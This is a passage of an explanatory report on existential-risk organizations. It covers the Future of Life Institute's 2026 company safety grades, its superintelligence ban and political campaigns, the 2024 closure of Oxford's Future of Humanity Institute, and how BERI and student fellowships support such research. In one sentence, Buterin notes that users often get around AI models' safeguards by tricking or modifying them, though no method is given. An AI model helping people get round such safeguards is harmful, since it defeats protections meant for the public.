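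Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though each graded only the areas they knew well. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. It appears to round down when converting scores to letter grades, so Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ rather than a B-, which starts at 2.7.

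The table below compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Company | Score, summer 2025 | Score, summer 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
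| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the seven companies graded in both years improved, and only xAI got worse. This is weak evidence that the grades changed anyone's behavior, because the institute changed some of the indicators between the two editions, and new laws in Europe and the United States were pushing companies to publish safety plans anyway.

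A higher score also does not necessarily mean that a company has become safer. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Three of the four still scored noticeably better than a year before, and Anthropic scored about the same.

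Existential safety was also the weakest area in the previous edition, published in December 2025, when every company got a D or an F, according to Fortune (2025). The graders have to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that keeps good practices secret.

### A ban on superintelligence

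In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than a six-month pause, calling for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that such a system could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, as well as five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. People with opposing politics also signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

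The ban puts the burden of proof on developers. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such rules with the approval of medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have judged them safe. The statement leaves out how safety would be tested. Drug regulators have an agreed procedure for testing medicines in trials, but there is no agreed test for whether people could control a superintelligent system.

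The statement also does not define "broad" or "strong". At Asilomar the institute kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Under that standard, just over a tenth of the experts could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Under a simple majority rule, a developer could go ahead while almost half of the experts thought it was unsafe. A short statement probably attracts more signers when it leaves such details open, but a law would have to settle them.

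### The campaign of 2026

In February 2026 the institute began advertising to voters. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that the institute could spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, several of which were considering new AI laws. The ads celebrate the workers who built America and say that machines cannot take pride in a hard day's work. In the announcement, Aguirre called the campaign "pro-human" and said it was not against technology.

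Meanwhile, the institute and other groups drafted a statement of shared principles in a series of workshops and approved it at a closed meeting in New Orleans. Hardin (2026) presented the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". Its supporters oppose giving AI legal personhood. They want companies to label AI systems so that people know they are not dealing with a human, and they want criminal penalties for executives whose companies cause certain serious harms.

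The coalition is unusually broad. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists about 40 organizations, including teachers' and actors' unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also endorsed it. These supporters distrust AI companies for different reasons. A union may want to protect jobs and a church may worry about family life, while the institute's main concern is losing control of AI. They can all support stricter rules, but they might disagree about which ones to give up in a negotiation.

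Many of them met again on 15 September at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Combs (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington* that politicians from both parties, labor leaders and Hollywood actors would take part. The institute put attendance at more than 650 in its *Communications*, while the *New York Times* put it at several hundred. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and wanted the president to act. The two men agreed more on the danger than on the remedy, since Bannon also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which could make a treaty harder to negotiate.

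Aguirre also co-founded a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and three others. Its more than 50 member organizations coordinate their work on state, federal and international AI policy. The coalition's slogan contrasts it with the AI industry's lobbyists.

After the midterm elections in November, Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of US policy, said in a *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning", and that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had chosen candidates who wanted to regulate AI. But candidates who support regulation can win for many other reasons, so we can't tell from the results alone how much voters cared about AI.

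### What the institute's polls measured

The institute says the public is on its side, and often cites its own polls as evidence. For the declaration, it asked Americans whether they agreed with each principle. The most popular was "Humanity must remain in control of AI", which 83% supported. The second most popular, with 77%, was that companies must not use emotional attachment to AI to exploit children or harm their wellbeing.

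Few people seem likely to oppose either principle. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and neither statement mentions a drawback, such as slower medical progress or falling behind China. Hardin reported figures only for the two most popular of the 33 principles. The head of an AI company could agree with both of these and still oppose a cap on computing power.

The institute's poll of 2,000 American adults for the superintelligence statement found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI for now. But that figure combines people who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable with those who would never allow it. The first group might accept much milder rules than a ban, depending on what they counted as proof.

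In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Because the question mentioned this drawback, the result is better evidence for Aguirre's claim that the public wants slower and more careful development, but it does not show that people would support his particular limits.

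### Hype and present harms

Within days of the pause letter, the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a reply. The institute had cited their research on the dangers of language models, but they thought the institute had drawn the wrong lesson from it. They argued that warnings about machines with human-level intelligence exaggerated what the companies' products could do and distracted people from harm the companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and using people's writing and art without permission. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks to identify AI-generated content.

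Progress in AI since 2023 has weakened the charge of exaggeration. The complaint that the letter neglected present harms was only partly fair, since it also warned about propaganda and job losses. The institute has since paid much more attention to such problems. Its latest index has nine indicators for current harms and four for existential safety. In March 2026 Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from harmful AI companions.

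AlgorithmWatch, which studies how automated systems affect society, makes a broader version of the criticism. It argues that treating superintelligence as humanity's destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic government, environmental limits or corporate accountability. A supporter of Aguirre could answer that his proposals would also hold companies to account, by making them pay for the harm their most dangerous systems cause. But his strictest rules would not cover simpler systems, such as a biased hiring program, so his proposals would do less for the people those systems harm.

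The ads' new emphasis on work and family creates a problem, because a voter who wants to keep chatbots away from children does not necessarily support a ban on superintelligence. If politicians respond only with a law on children's chatbots, the campaign will have achieved something useful without reducing the danger that worries the institute most.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift made much of this growth possible, publicly distanced himself from the institute in March 2026. He had expected the institute to be able to sell $10 million to $25 million worth of the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency he gave it, but it raised about $500 million. According to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?*, he had supported a plan to work on biological, nuclear and AI risks and to help people find out what is true, but he thinks the institute has since turned to political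 and cultural campaigning.

Buterin fears that large, well-funded political campaigns will produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intends this. His example is building safeguards into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. Users can often get around a model's safeguards by tricking or modifying it. If governments depend on these safeguards anyway, he expects them to ban AI models that anyone can download and change next. After that, governments might help one trusted company dominate the world, which would turn everyone else into its enemy.

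The institute told Buterin that the situation had changed since 2021, that general AI was getting closer, and that it needed to counter AI companies' spending on lobbying, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. One industry-backed campaign group did start with more than $100 million, at least 12 times the maximum budget for the institute's ads, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. By October, however, that group had reported no new donations for a quarter, while groups that favored AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. The need to match the industry's spending is now a weaker reason for the institute's own campaign.

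In his essay, Aguirre answers another part of the objection. He also fears that a few companies will gain too much power, and he would put limits on hardware rather than help a trusted company win. Such limits are much harder to get around than a model's refusal to answer. But someone would have to inspect data centers and enforce the limits around the world, and a government could abuse that authority. Aguirre compares his plan with agreements to control nuclear weapons, which have slowed the weapons' spread without a world government. Inspectors would have a harder job with AI, because the chips also have many harmless uses.

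Buterin would rather fund defenses, and has committed about $40 million to secure hardware and software. Better security would help against hackers no matter who builds the most powerful AI, but it is less clear that it would protect people from a system much more intelligent than the defenses' designers. He also supports some political action. He praised the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that in December 2026 he supported international oversight of advanced AI along with open access to models.

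### The cost to scientific standing

DeepMind's founders helped organize the institute's first conference in 2015. The institute now buys ads against AI companies, which would make it harder to bring their leaders together for a frank discussion. Campaigning can also divide people who worry about AI. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* distinguishes supporters of voluntary commitments from those who want binding rules, and the institute is firmly in the second group.

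The institute could reply that conferences and voluntary principles did not stop the race, so it has little reason to protect its standing with the companies. It has also kept the respect of some leading scientists, including Bengio and Russell, who endorsed the declaration. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index still answered its survey.

The conflict between the institute's roles is clearest in the index. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the survey. If the graders gave equal weight to all ten indicators in that area, these two would account for about 3% of the overall grade. That is too little to change most of the results, but including these indicators gives a company with a bad grade an easy excuse to dismiss the index. Some of the graders are also allies in the campaign. Russell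 presented *Slaughterbots* for the institute, and David Krueger founded Evitable, which supports the declaration. The institute could easily remove some of the doubt about the grades by no longer giving companies credit for supporting its own policies.

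## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute had less freedom than the Future of Life Institute, which could turn to political campaigning without anyone's permission, because Oxford employed its staff and held its grants. It had to deal with the university largely through the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze its hiring in 2020, and the university closed it less than four years later.

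Oxford has said very little about its reasons. Most of what we know comes from former staff, who disagree about how to divide the blame between the faculty and Bostrom.

### Worsening relations and the 2020 freeze

Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty got worse after Chris Timpson became its chair in 2018. Timpson declined to comment, so this account comes only from the former staff. The institute was also growing quickly at the time, which would have made more work for the faculty whoever was in charge.

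Some of the staff anticipated trouble. In 2019, they listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them, according to Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Many people suggested some kind of administrative obstruction, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Another popular suggestion was that too much of the institute's research would stay in private documents and have little effect on the world. The list itself also seems to have stayed private and had little effect.

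Bostrom told Ough he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the faculty was introducing more rules and procedures. The hiring freeze followed in late 2020 and shocked the staff, despite the earlier warnings. The faculty also stopped the institute from raising money. According to *Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI*, an anonymous post from March 2023, the hiring freeze was supposed to last until the institute resolved its administrative problems. The post does not list those problems, and Oxford has never published conditions for lifting the freeze.

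The hiring freeze was especially damaging to the institute because most of its contracts were short. Suppose 40 people had three-year contracts with evenly spread starting dates, and the institute extended 30% of them, roughly its usual rate. Without new hires, only 12 people would be left after three years, even if nobody resigned. In practice, the faculty sometimes agreed to exceptions, but some people also left early. By June 2022, the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

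### Departures and failed rescue plans

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the program for young researchers, resigned. He explained why in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with the staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and gave his own research priority over the institute's relationship with Oxford.

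The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it to them. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter presumably confirmed complaints the faculty already had, and it came from one of the institute's own senior people. Cotton-Barratt later said that he had hoped to help the institute improve and that Bostrom had done a great job of building it.

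The AI governance team also left in 2021 to become an independent organization. That year the remaining staff moved into Trajan House, an office building they shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. The move brought them closer to people who valued their work, but it probably didn't improve their standing in the faculty, which had never shown much interest in effective altruism.

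The freeze also made it hard to replace the people who kept the institute running. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. According to Sandberg, the institute also lost the ability to update its website that year.

Senior staff tried to find a way out. They considered several plans:

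- Bostrom would remain in charge of research but hand over management to a chief executive.
- The institute would join one of Oxford's colleges.
- It would transfer to the Faculty of Physics.
- It would leave the university altogether.

None of these happened. Staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued their connection with it. They held talks with the physicists, and some staff suspect the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer, but nobody has published evidence of this. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly to this.

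In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give large sums to longtermist causes, and for a few months it looked as though he might help the institute. Some of its members flew to the Bahamas to meet his team, though Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. The institute would probably have had trouble accepting his money while the faculty's ban on fundraising lasted. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its customers' losses embarrassed those who had been close to Bankman-Fried.

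### The 1996 email and the investigation

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, together with an apology. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he said that somebody was searching the archives of the Extropians' mailing list for embarrassing material and that he wanted to publish the worst of his own messages first. The person searching was Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism. Bostrom had written the email at 23, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, and said he had apologized to the list within 24 hours.

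The new apology caused almost as much trouble as the email. Bostrom called the email disgusting and said that unequal access to education, food and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in ability. But he also left open whether genes played a role, and he discussed the meaning of "eugenics". The anonymous post said that he seemed not to have shown the apology to anyone else first. A colleague or press officer would probably have advised him to cut everything after the first paragraph.

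Oxford announced an investigation and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible". The Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared a building with the institute, also condemned Bostrom's words, and the acting director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said the apology should have clearly rejected "race science". Jonas Sandbrink, by then the only full-time researcher left on the institute's biosecurity team, resigned and criticized Bostrom's "careless attitude" to social justice.

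The anonymous poster urged Bostrom to step down as director but stay at the institute as a researcher, and did not expect the faculty to lift the freeze while he was in charge. One commenter replied that Bostrom was the main reason the institute's work was so good, and that closing it properly would be better than handing it to someone who would make it ordinary. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked closely with Bostrom from 2011 to 2015, suggested appointing a co-director with real power. He recalled that he had regularly talked Bostrom out of ideas that would have annoyed the university for no good reason.

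Oxford suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. His staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but the university would discuss this only with the institute's director, a former member told Ough. Since Bostrom was the director, nobody could negotiate for the institute.

The investigation ended in Bostrom's favor on 10 August 2023. Oxford told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The only public record of this finding is an excerpt that Bostrom added to his apology, so we don't know whether the investigators also criticized him.

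### The closure and what Oxford said about it

Bostrom went back to work, but before the end of the year the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, found out the institute was closing when a university IT worker came to his desk in March 2024 and told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book, and later said he felt relieved. He had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

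Oxford has publicly thanked the researchers and praised their contribution without explaining why it closed the institute. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the closure had been a "difficult decision" (*Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough sent the university a detailed list of questions, it replied with a general statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research.

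Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the email had played any part, and the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account or explained why the faculty imposed the freeze or why none of the rescue plans worked.

These gaps affect how far we can trust the story. Ough interviewed many people, but most of those who spoke about the conflict had worked for the institute or sympathized with it. Sandberg wrote its final report as a friend of the people involved. Former staff are good sources on what happened inside the institute, but they could only guess at what the faculty wanted.

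### How the friction worked

One of the institute's administrators invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, it took that many emails to get one small grant into the institute's account within the faculty after both the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes per email, that is about 26 hours, or more than three working days. Some of the emails presumably came from the faculty's own administrators, so the process wasted their time too.

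Delays could also stop a project. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who had led the institute's work on forecasting COVID-19, wanted to expand it worldwide and warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but Kulveit needed to hire software engineers from outside Oxford, and the university found it too difficult to accept the grant on those terms. He dropped the plan. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis, and that he worried this would also be a problem for other risks the institute studied.

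The institute caused friction too. Its staff used Gmail when the university wanted them to use Outlook, and traveled without filling in risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. Each offense was minor, but it gave a faculty administrator extra work and a reason to check the institute's next request more carefully.

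Ó hÉigeartaigh has described how much a little cooperation could help. When he arrived in 2011, his colleagues saw the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month to go through the institute's plans. Nearly all the plans were possible, though sometimes the institute had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. The administrator was soon working overtime to help the institute meet its deadlines.

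Sandberg's final report accepts part of the blame. Its section on failures makes three main admissions:

- The institute did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty.
- It made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take them.
- It did not replace its informal structure with a suitable one as it grew.

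Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to find "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders". Ó hÉigeartaigh had been one, but he went to Cambridge to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

The same report says the institute gave little weight to organizational politics, and presents this as part of what made it special. This probably helped the research, because people who are not trying to please a committee can choose stranger questions. But most of the institute's disputes with the faculty seem to have been about procedures rather than ideas, and it could have filled in risk assessments without changing anything it published.

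### Testing the explanations against the dates

Former staff and outside commentators have proposed five main explanations for the closure. The table shows when the problem each one describes first appears in the record.

| Explanation | Who offers it | First sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom handled the relationship badly | Ó hÉigeartaigh; Cotton-Barratt in part | 2011–2015 |
| The institute and the faculty were a poor match | Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director | 2015–2017 |
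| The faculty obstructed the institute | Bostrom and Sandberg | 2018–2020 |
| Oxford could not manage the institute | Oxford, according to Bostrom | 2018–2020 |
| The institute damaged Oxford's reputation | Some outside commentators | November 2022 |

The freeze began about two years before FTX fell and Bostrom's email came out, so neither event could have started the institute's decline. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday* took part in a review of the institute's position at Oxford before the email became public, and recalls that relations were "already highly dysfunctional."

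Both scandals may still have hastened the closure. An institute under a hiring freeze needs allies, and the apology lost it some. Bostrom's suspension also came when contracts were running out and the institute badly needed someone to argue for a transfer. Oxford's denial that the email influenced its decision is weak evidence, since the university had just cleared Bostrom and could hardly say it was closing his institute because of the same complaint.

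Bostrom and Sandberg blame the faculty's bureaucracy. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation", and Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* quotes Bostrom describing a "death by bureaucracy". The timing fits their account, since staff noticed a change under the new chair two years before the freeze. The faculty also seems to have singled out the institute, since the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, was still advertising jobs in 2021.

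It is much easier to show that the faculty was slow than that it was hostile. An administrator trying to wear the institute down might demand 308 emails, but so might an overworked one with many rules to follow. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and similar measures were meant to throttle the institute. If the anonymous post is right, the faculty meant the freeze to last only until the institute put its administration in order.

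Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Bostrom's handling of the faculty was probably the biggest single cause. His evidence goes back further than anyone else's, and he had no obvious reason to invent faults in an institute he had worked hard for. Cotton-Barratt independently made a similar criticism while he still worked there. Carla Zoe Cremer, a former researcher at the institute who co-wrote "Democratising Risk", told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute that depended on politics.

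However, Bostrom had run the institute since 2005, and it had survived his habits for 15 years, so something else must have changed. Ó hÉigeartaigh also believes that nobody else could have founded the institute, because it took someone very stubborn to resist the pressure to do ordinary academic work. A more accommodating director might have stayed on good terms with Oxford but run a less original institute.

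The institute and the faculty were a poor match. Bowerman, who was assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said that when the faculty's expert on ancient philosophy retired after 40 years, it would look for another, while he wanted to hire for whatever subject seemed most important at the time.

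This difference had existed from the beginning, but it mattered more as the institute grew. The institute eventually became bigger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. A faculty can easily tolerate a few unconventional researchers, but it will worry more about a large organization whose work it does not respect and whose mistakes it must answer for. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes a comment comparing the institute to a fish that had outgrown its hole and could enlarge it only by upsetting the neighbors.

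Oxford told Bostrom that it was closing the institute for lack of capacity, and Sandberg's account from inside the institute gives this some support. He writes that a large part of the institute's biggest grant went unspent, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and partly because of the freeze. The philosophy faculty mostly employs philosophers, so it would have had little experience of recruiting biologists and software engineers.

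If administrative capacity was the whole problem, Oxford could have solved it by letting the institute move to another department or leave the university. The institute had money, and its donors might have paid for more administrators. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised it would be a home for "big-picture thinking". This suggests that Oxford had not lost interest in the subject, but it does not prove that Oxford's reason was false, because a new lab may need much less administration than the institute did.

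At a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, Ord said the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Judging by the dates, the causes also seem to have made one another worse. The institute's growth created more paperwork than the faculty could easily handle, and its carelessness about procedures added to the load. The faculty responded with more rules, which made the institute's staff even less willing to cooperate. That is enough to explain why relations broke down by 2020, but only the university's own records could show why Oxford chose to close the institute instead of moving it.

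## Whether universities are good hosts

The Future of Humanity Institute needed Oxford's consent for so much because it was legally part of the university, as most university research centers are. Such a center normally cannot employ anyone or hold money in its own name. Donations for its work go to the university, and the center can spend them only through the university's procedures.

### What a host gives and takes

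A rich center can therefore still be unable to hire. The Future of Humanity Institute never managed to spend all of a £13.3 million grant, which came from a donation Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Sandberg says the donation was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Ordinary delays also use up funded time. If a donor pays for three years of work and the university takes nine months to fill the post, a quarter of the time has gone before the researcher arrives.

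Hosts also influence whom a center can hire. Ough notes that new staff at the institute had to fit into Oxford's pay scales, although some of its administrators could have earned far more at companies. Sandberg adds that Oxford's insistence on conventional credentials sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups.

University researchers are generally free to publish what they like, but a center has less freedom to act as an organization. Few universities would let a center spend millions of dollars on political advertising, as the Future of Life Institute did this year.

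Universities offer research centers libraries, laboratories and experts in almost every subject, and they can award degrees. The Future of Humanity Institute paid for scholarships that attracted Oxford doctoral students from law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. A university's name also helps a new group get attention. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, an assessment for donors, Stanford gave the young initiative credibility and helped it bring prominent people together.

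Bostrom described another advantage in a 2018 poem about Oxford. He wrote that the university's inefficiency left "spaces and hiding places" for unusual work, and that odd people attracted less ridicule there. But in 2020 the faculty froze his institute's hiring.

A university can last for centuries, but it doesn't promise the same to its centers, and both Oxford institutes closed within 20 years.

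### Which differences explain survival?

| Center | Host | Staff | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Many disciplines; about 40 at its peak | About 19; closed |
| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Mainly philosophers and economists | 7; closed |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Many disciplines; 18 full-time in early 2025 | 14 |
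| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | Many disciplines | 10 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | None | Never more than five | 15 |
| Future of Life Institute | None | More than 20 full-time | 12 |

The Global Priorities Institute employed philosophers and economists and published in mainstream journals, much as a cautious adviser might have recommended to Bostrom. In November 2024 Ough cited it as a comparable organization that had survived the same bureaucracy, and described it as "more academically legible" than Bostrom's institute. It closed eight months later. Respectable publications were evidently not enough to keep it open, though the faculty may have had nothing to do with the closure.

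Hiring from many disciplines doesn't doom a center either, since CSER has done so and is still open.

A center's size relative to its host fits the record better. The Future of Humanity Institute outgrew the faculty that had to process its paperwork. At Cambridge, both centers now belong to an institute that exists largely to house this kind of research. CSER started in a humanities research center rather than a department with a single discipline to protect. But the Global Priorities Institute does not seem to have been unusually large, so size cannot explain both closures.

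Personal relations probably helped CSER at Cambridge too. Rees had led Trinity College and the Royal Society, and Price held a chair in philosophy, so CSER's founders knew how the university worked and could ask senior colleagues for help. Bostrom, by contrast, had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher. CSER also had Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had learned at Oxford how to maintain good relations with a faculty administrator.

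These explanations are hard to separate because there are only four university centers, all at Oxford or Cambridge. Any other difference between the two universities could explain the results equally well.

Oxford's record suggests that the choice of department matters. Bostrom's first funding came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, where Ord works today. Sandberg remembers the school as cutting across faculties. It encouraged its institutes to work together and asked how their research could change the world. The school paid for much of the institute's early work, but the Faculty of Philosophy controlled the institute's appointments. A founder who wants a university's advantages might do better in a unit like the Martin School than in a traditional faculty, provided the unit can also employ the staff and hold the money.

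### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

Some research groups stay at their universities and get outside help with the procedures. The main source of this help is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that the AI researcher Andrew Critch founded in 2017. BERI usually gives groups services instead of money. It buys equipment or hires assistants for them, so the donor's money never enters the university's accounts.

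BERI lists equipment, software, food and an Uber account among its common purchases. A university can buy most of these things, but it may require an approved supplier or several signatures. When Open Philanthropy explained a $70,000 grant for BERI's 2024 trial program, it said such support could be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

BERI first supported groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. After providing about $1 million of support, it invited applications from other universities. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

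A recent job notice shows how the arrangement works. A robotics laboratory at Princeton wanted an assistant to help with research administration and publications. BERI would employ the assistant for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, initially for six months. The total, roughly $9,000 to $13,000, is small for Princeton, but the laboratory would not need to create a university post. Elizabeth Cooper, BERI's executive director, described the job on the Effective Altruism Forum and wrote that BERI was supporting more than 115 collaborations in 15 countries.

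BERI can also employ researchers and engineers on its own terms. Its highest-paid employee in 2024 was Anthony Barrett, a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who earned about $213,000 as a senior policy analyst. A machine-learning engineer earned about $156,000.

BERI spent $7.57 million that year, according to a copy of its tax filing on Siviq. About $3.9 million went to university collaborations, including $200,000 for trials with new groups. Another $3.2 million went to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that BERI was helping to run. The remaining $400,000 or so went to management and fundraising. BERI spent $1.8 million more than it received and finished the year with net assets of $4.3 million.

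In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 people it had worked with, and 28 replied. On average, they said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their effort. People who liked the service may have been more likely to answer. If all the projects of the 30 who didn't reply would have happened anyway, the 35% would fall to about 17%, which would still be a useful result for a service that mostly handles purchases and payroll.

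This workaround has limits, because BERI can hire an assistant but can't give a researcher a university post or make a faculty renew a contract. It supported work at Oxford but could not prevent the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute. BERI also depends on very few people. In an advertisement for a deputy director, it said the post would be only its second "core" hire in five years, because its other staff worked inside the groups it supported. The deputy director at the time spent about 35% of her time helping university groups directly, and much of the rest on management and finance. If the core team left, dozens of groups could lose BERI's help at once.

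### Student programs at Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago

Universities also have students, and several programs try to interest them in catastrophic risks before they choose a career. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative started in May 2020. Two of its professors, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, taught a class on preventing human extinction, and the initiative added conferences and a summer fellowship. In 2025 it offered Stanford students $8,000 for ten weeks of research on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or environmental collapse, according to Stanford University's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*. A mentor advised each student weekly.

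Even Stanford's program has used BERI. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $210,000 to pay stipends to the program's summer fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

Nandini Shiralkar founded a summer fellowship in Cambridge during the pandemic as part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a network of students and academics. In 2022 CERI offered ten weeks of paid research, with AI as one of several tracks. The fellowship then became a separate organization, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), fiscally sponsored by the research group Rethink Priorities. It brought 31 fellows to Cambridge in 2023, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship* (2023).

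ERA still benefited from having a university nearby. CSER researchers gave six of the eight talks in its introductory workshop that year. Over eight weeks ERA held 34 events with speakers, on subjects from nuclear negotiations to reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. The organizers told fellows that there was no official view they had to accept, and invited both supporters and critics of effective altruism. Fellows rated their satisfaction with the knowledge they gained at 8.4 out of 10, but only 7.1 for research skills. One fellow gave the events 9 for quality and 2 for organization.

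By 2024, the fellowship covered only AI. For 2027, ERA offers £10,000, a desk in its own Cambridge office and the chance of at least six more months of paid work. It argues that the next two or three years could be critical for reducing the risks of advanced AI.

MATS has also become an independent organization, after growing out of the Stanford initiative and operating through BERI. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and its main funding partner, Good Ventures, in 2025, more than two and a half times BERI's total spending in 2024. The Stanford initiative has kept its broad remit and held a symposium on emerging technologies and existential risk in 2026.

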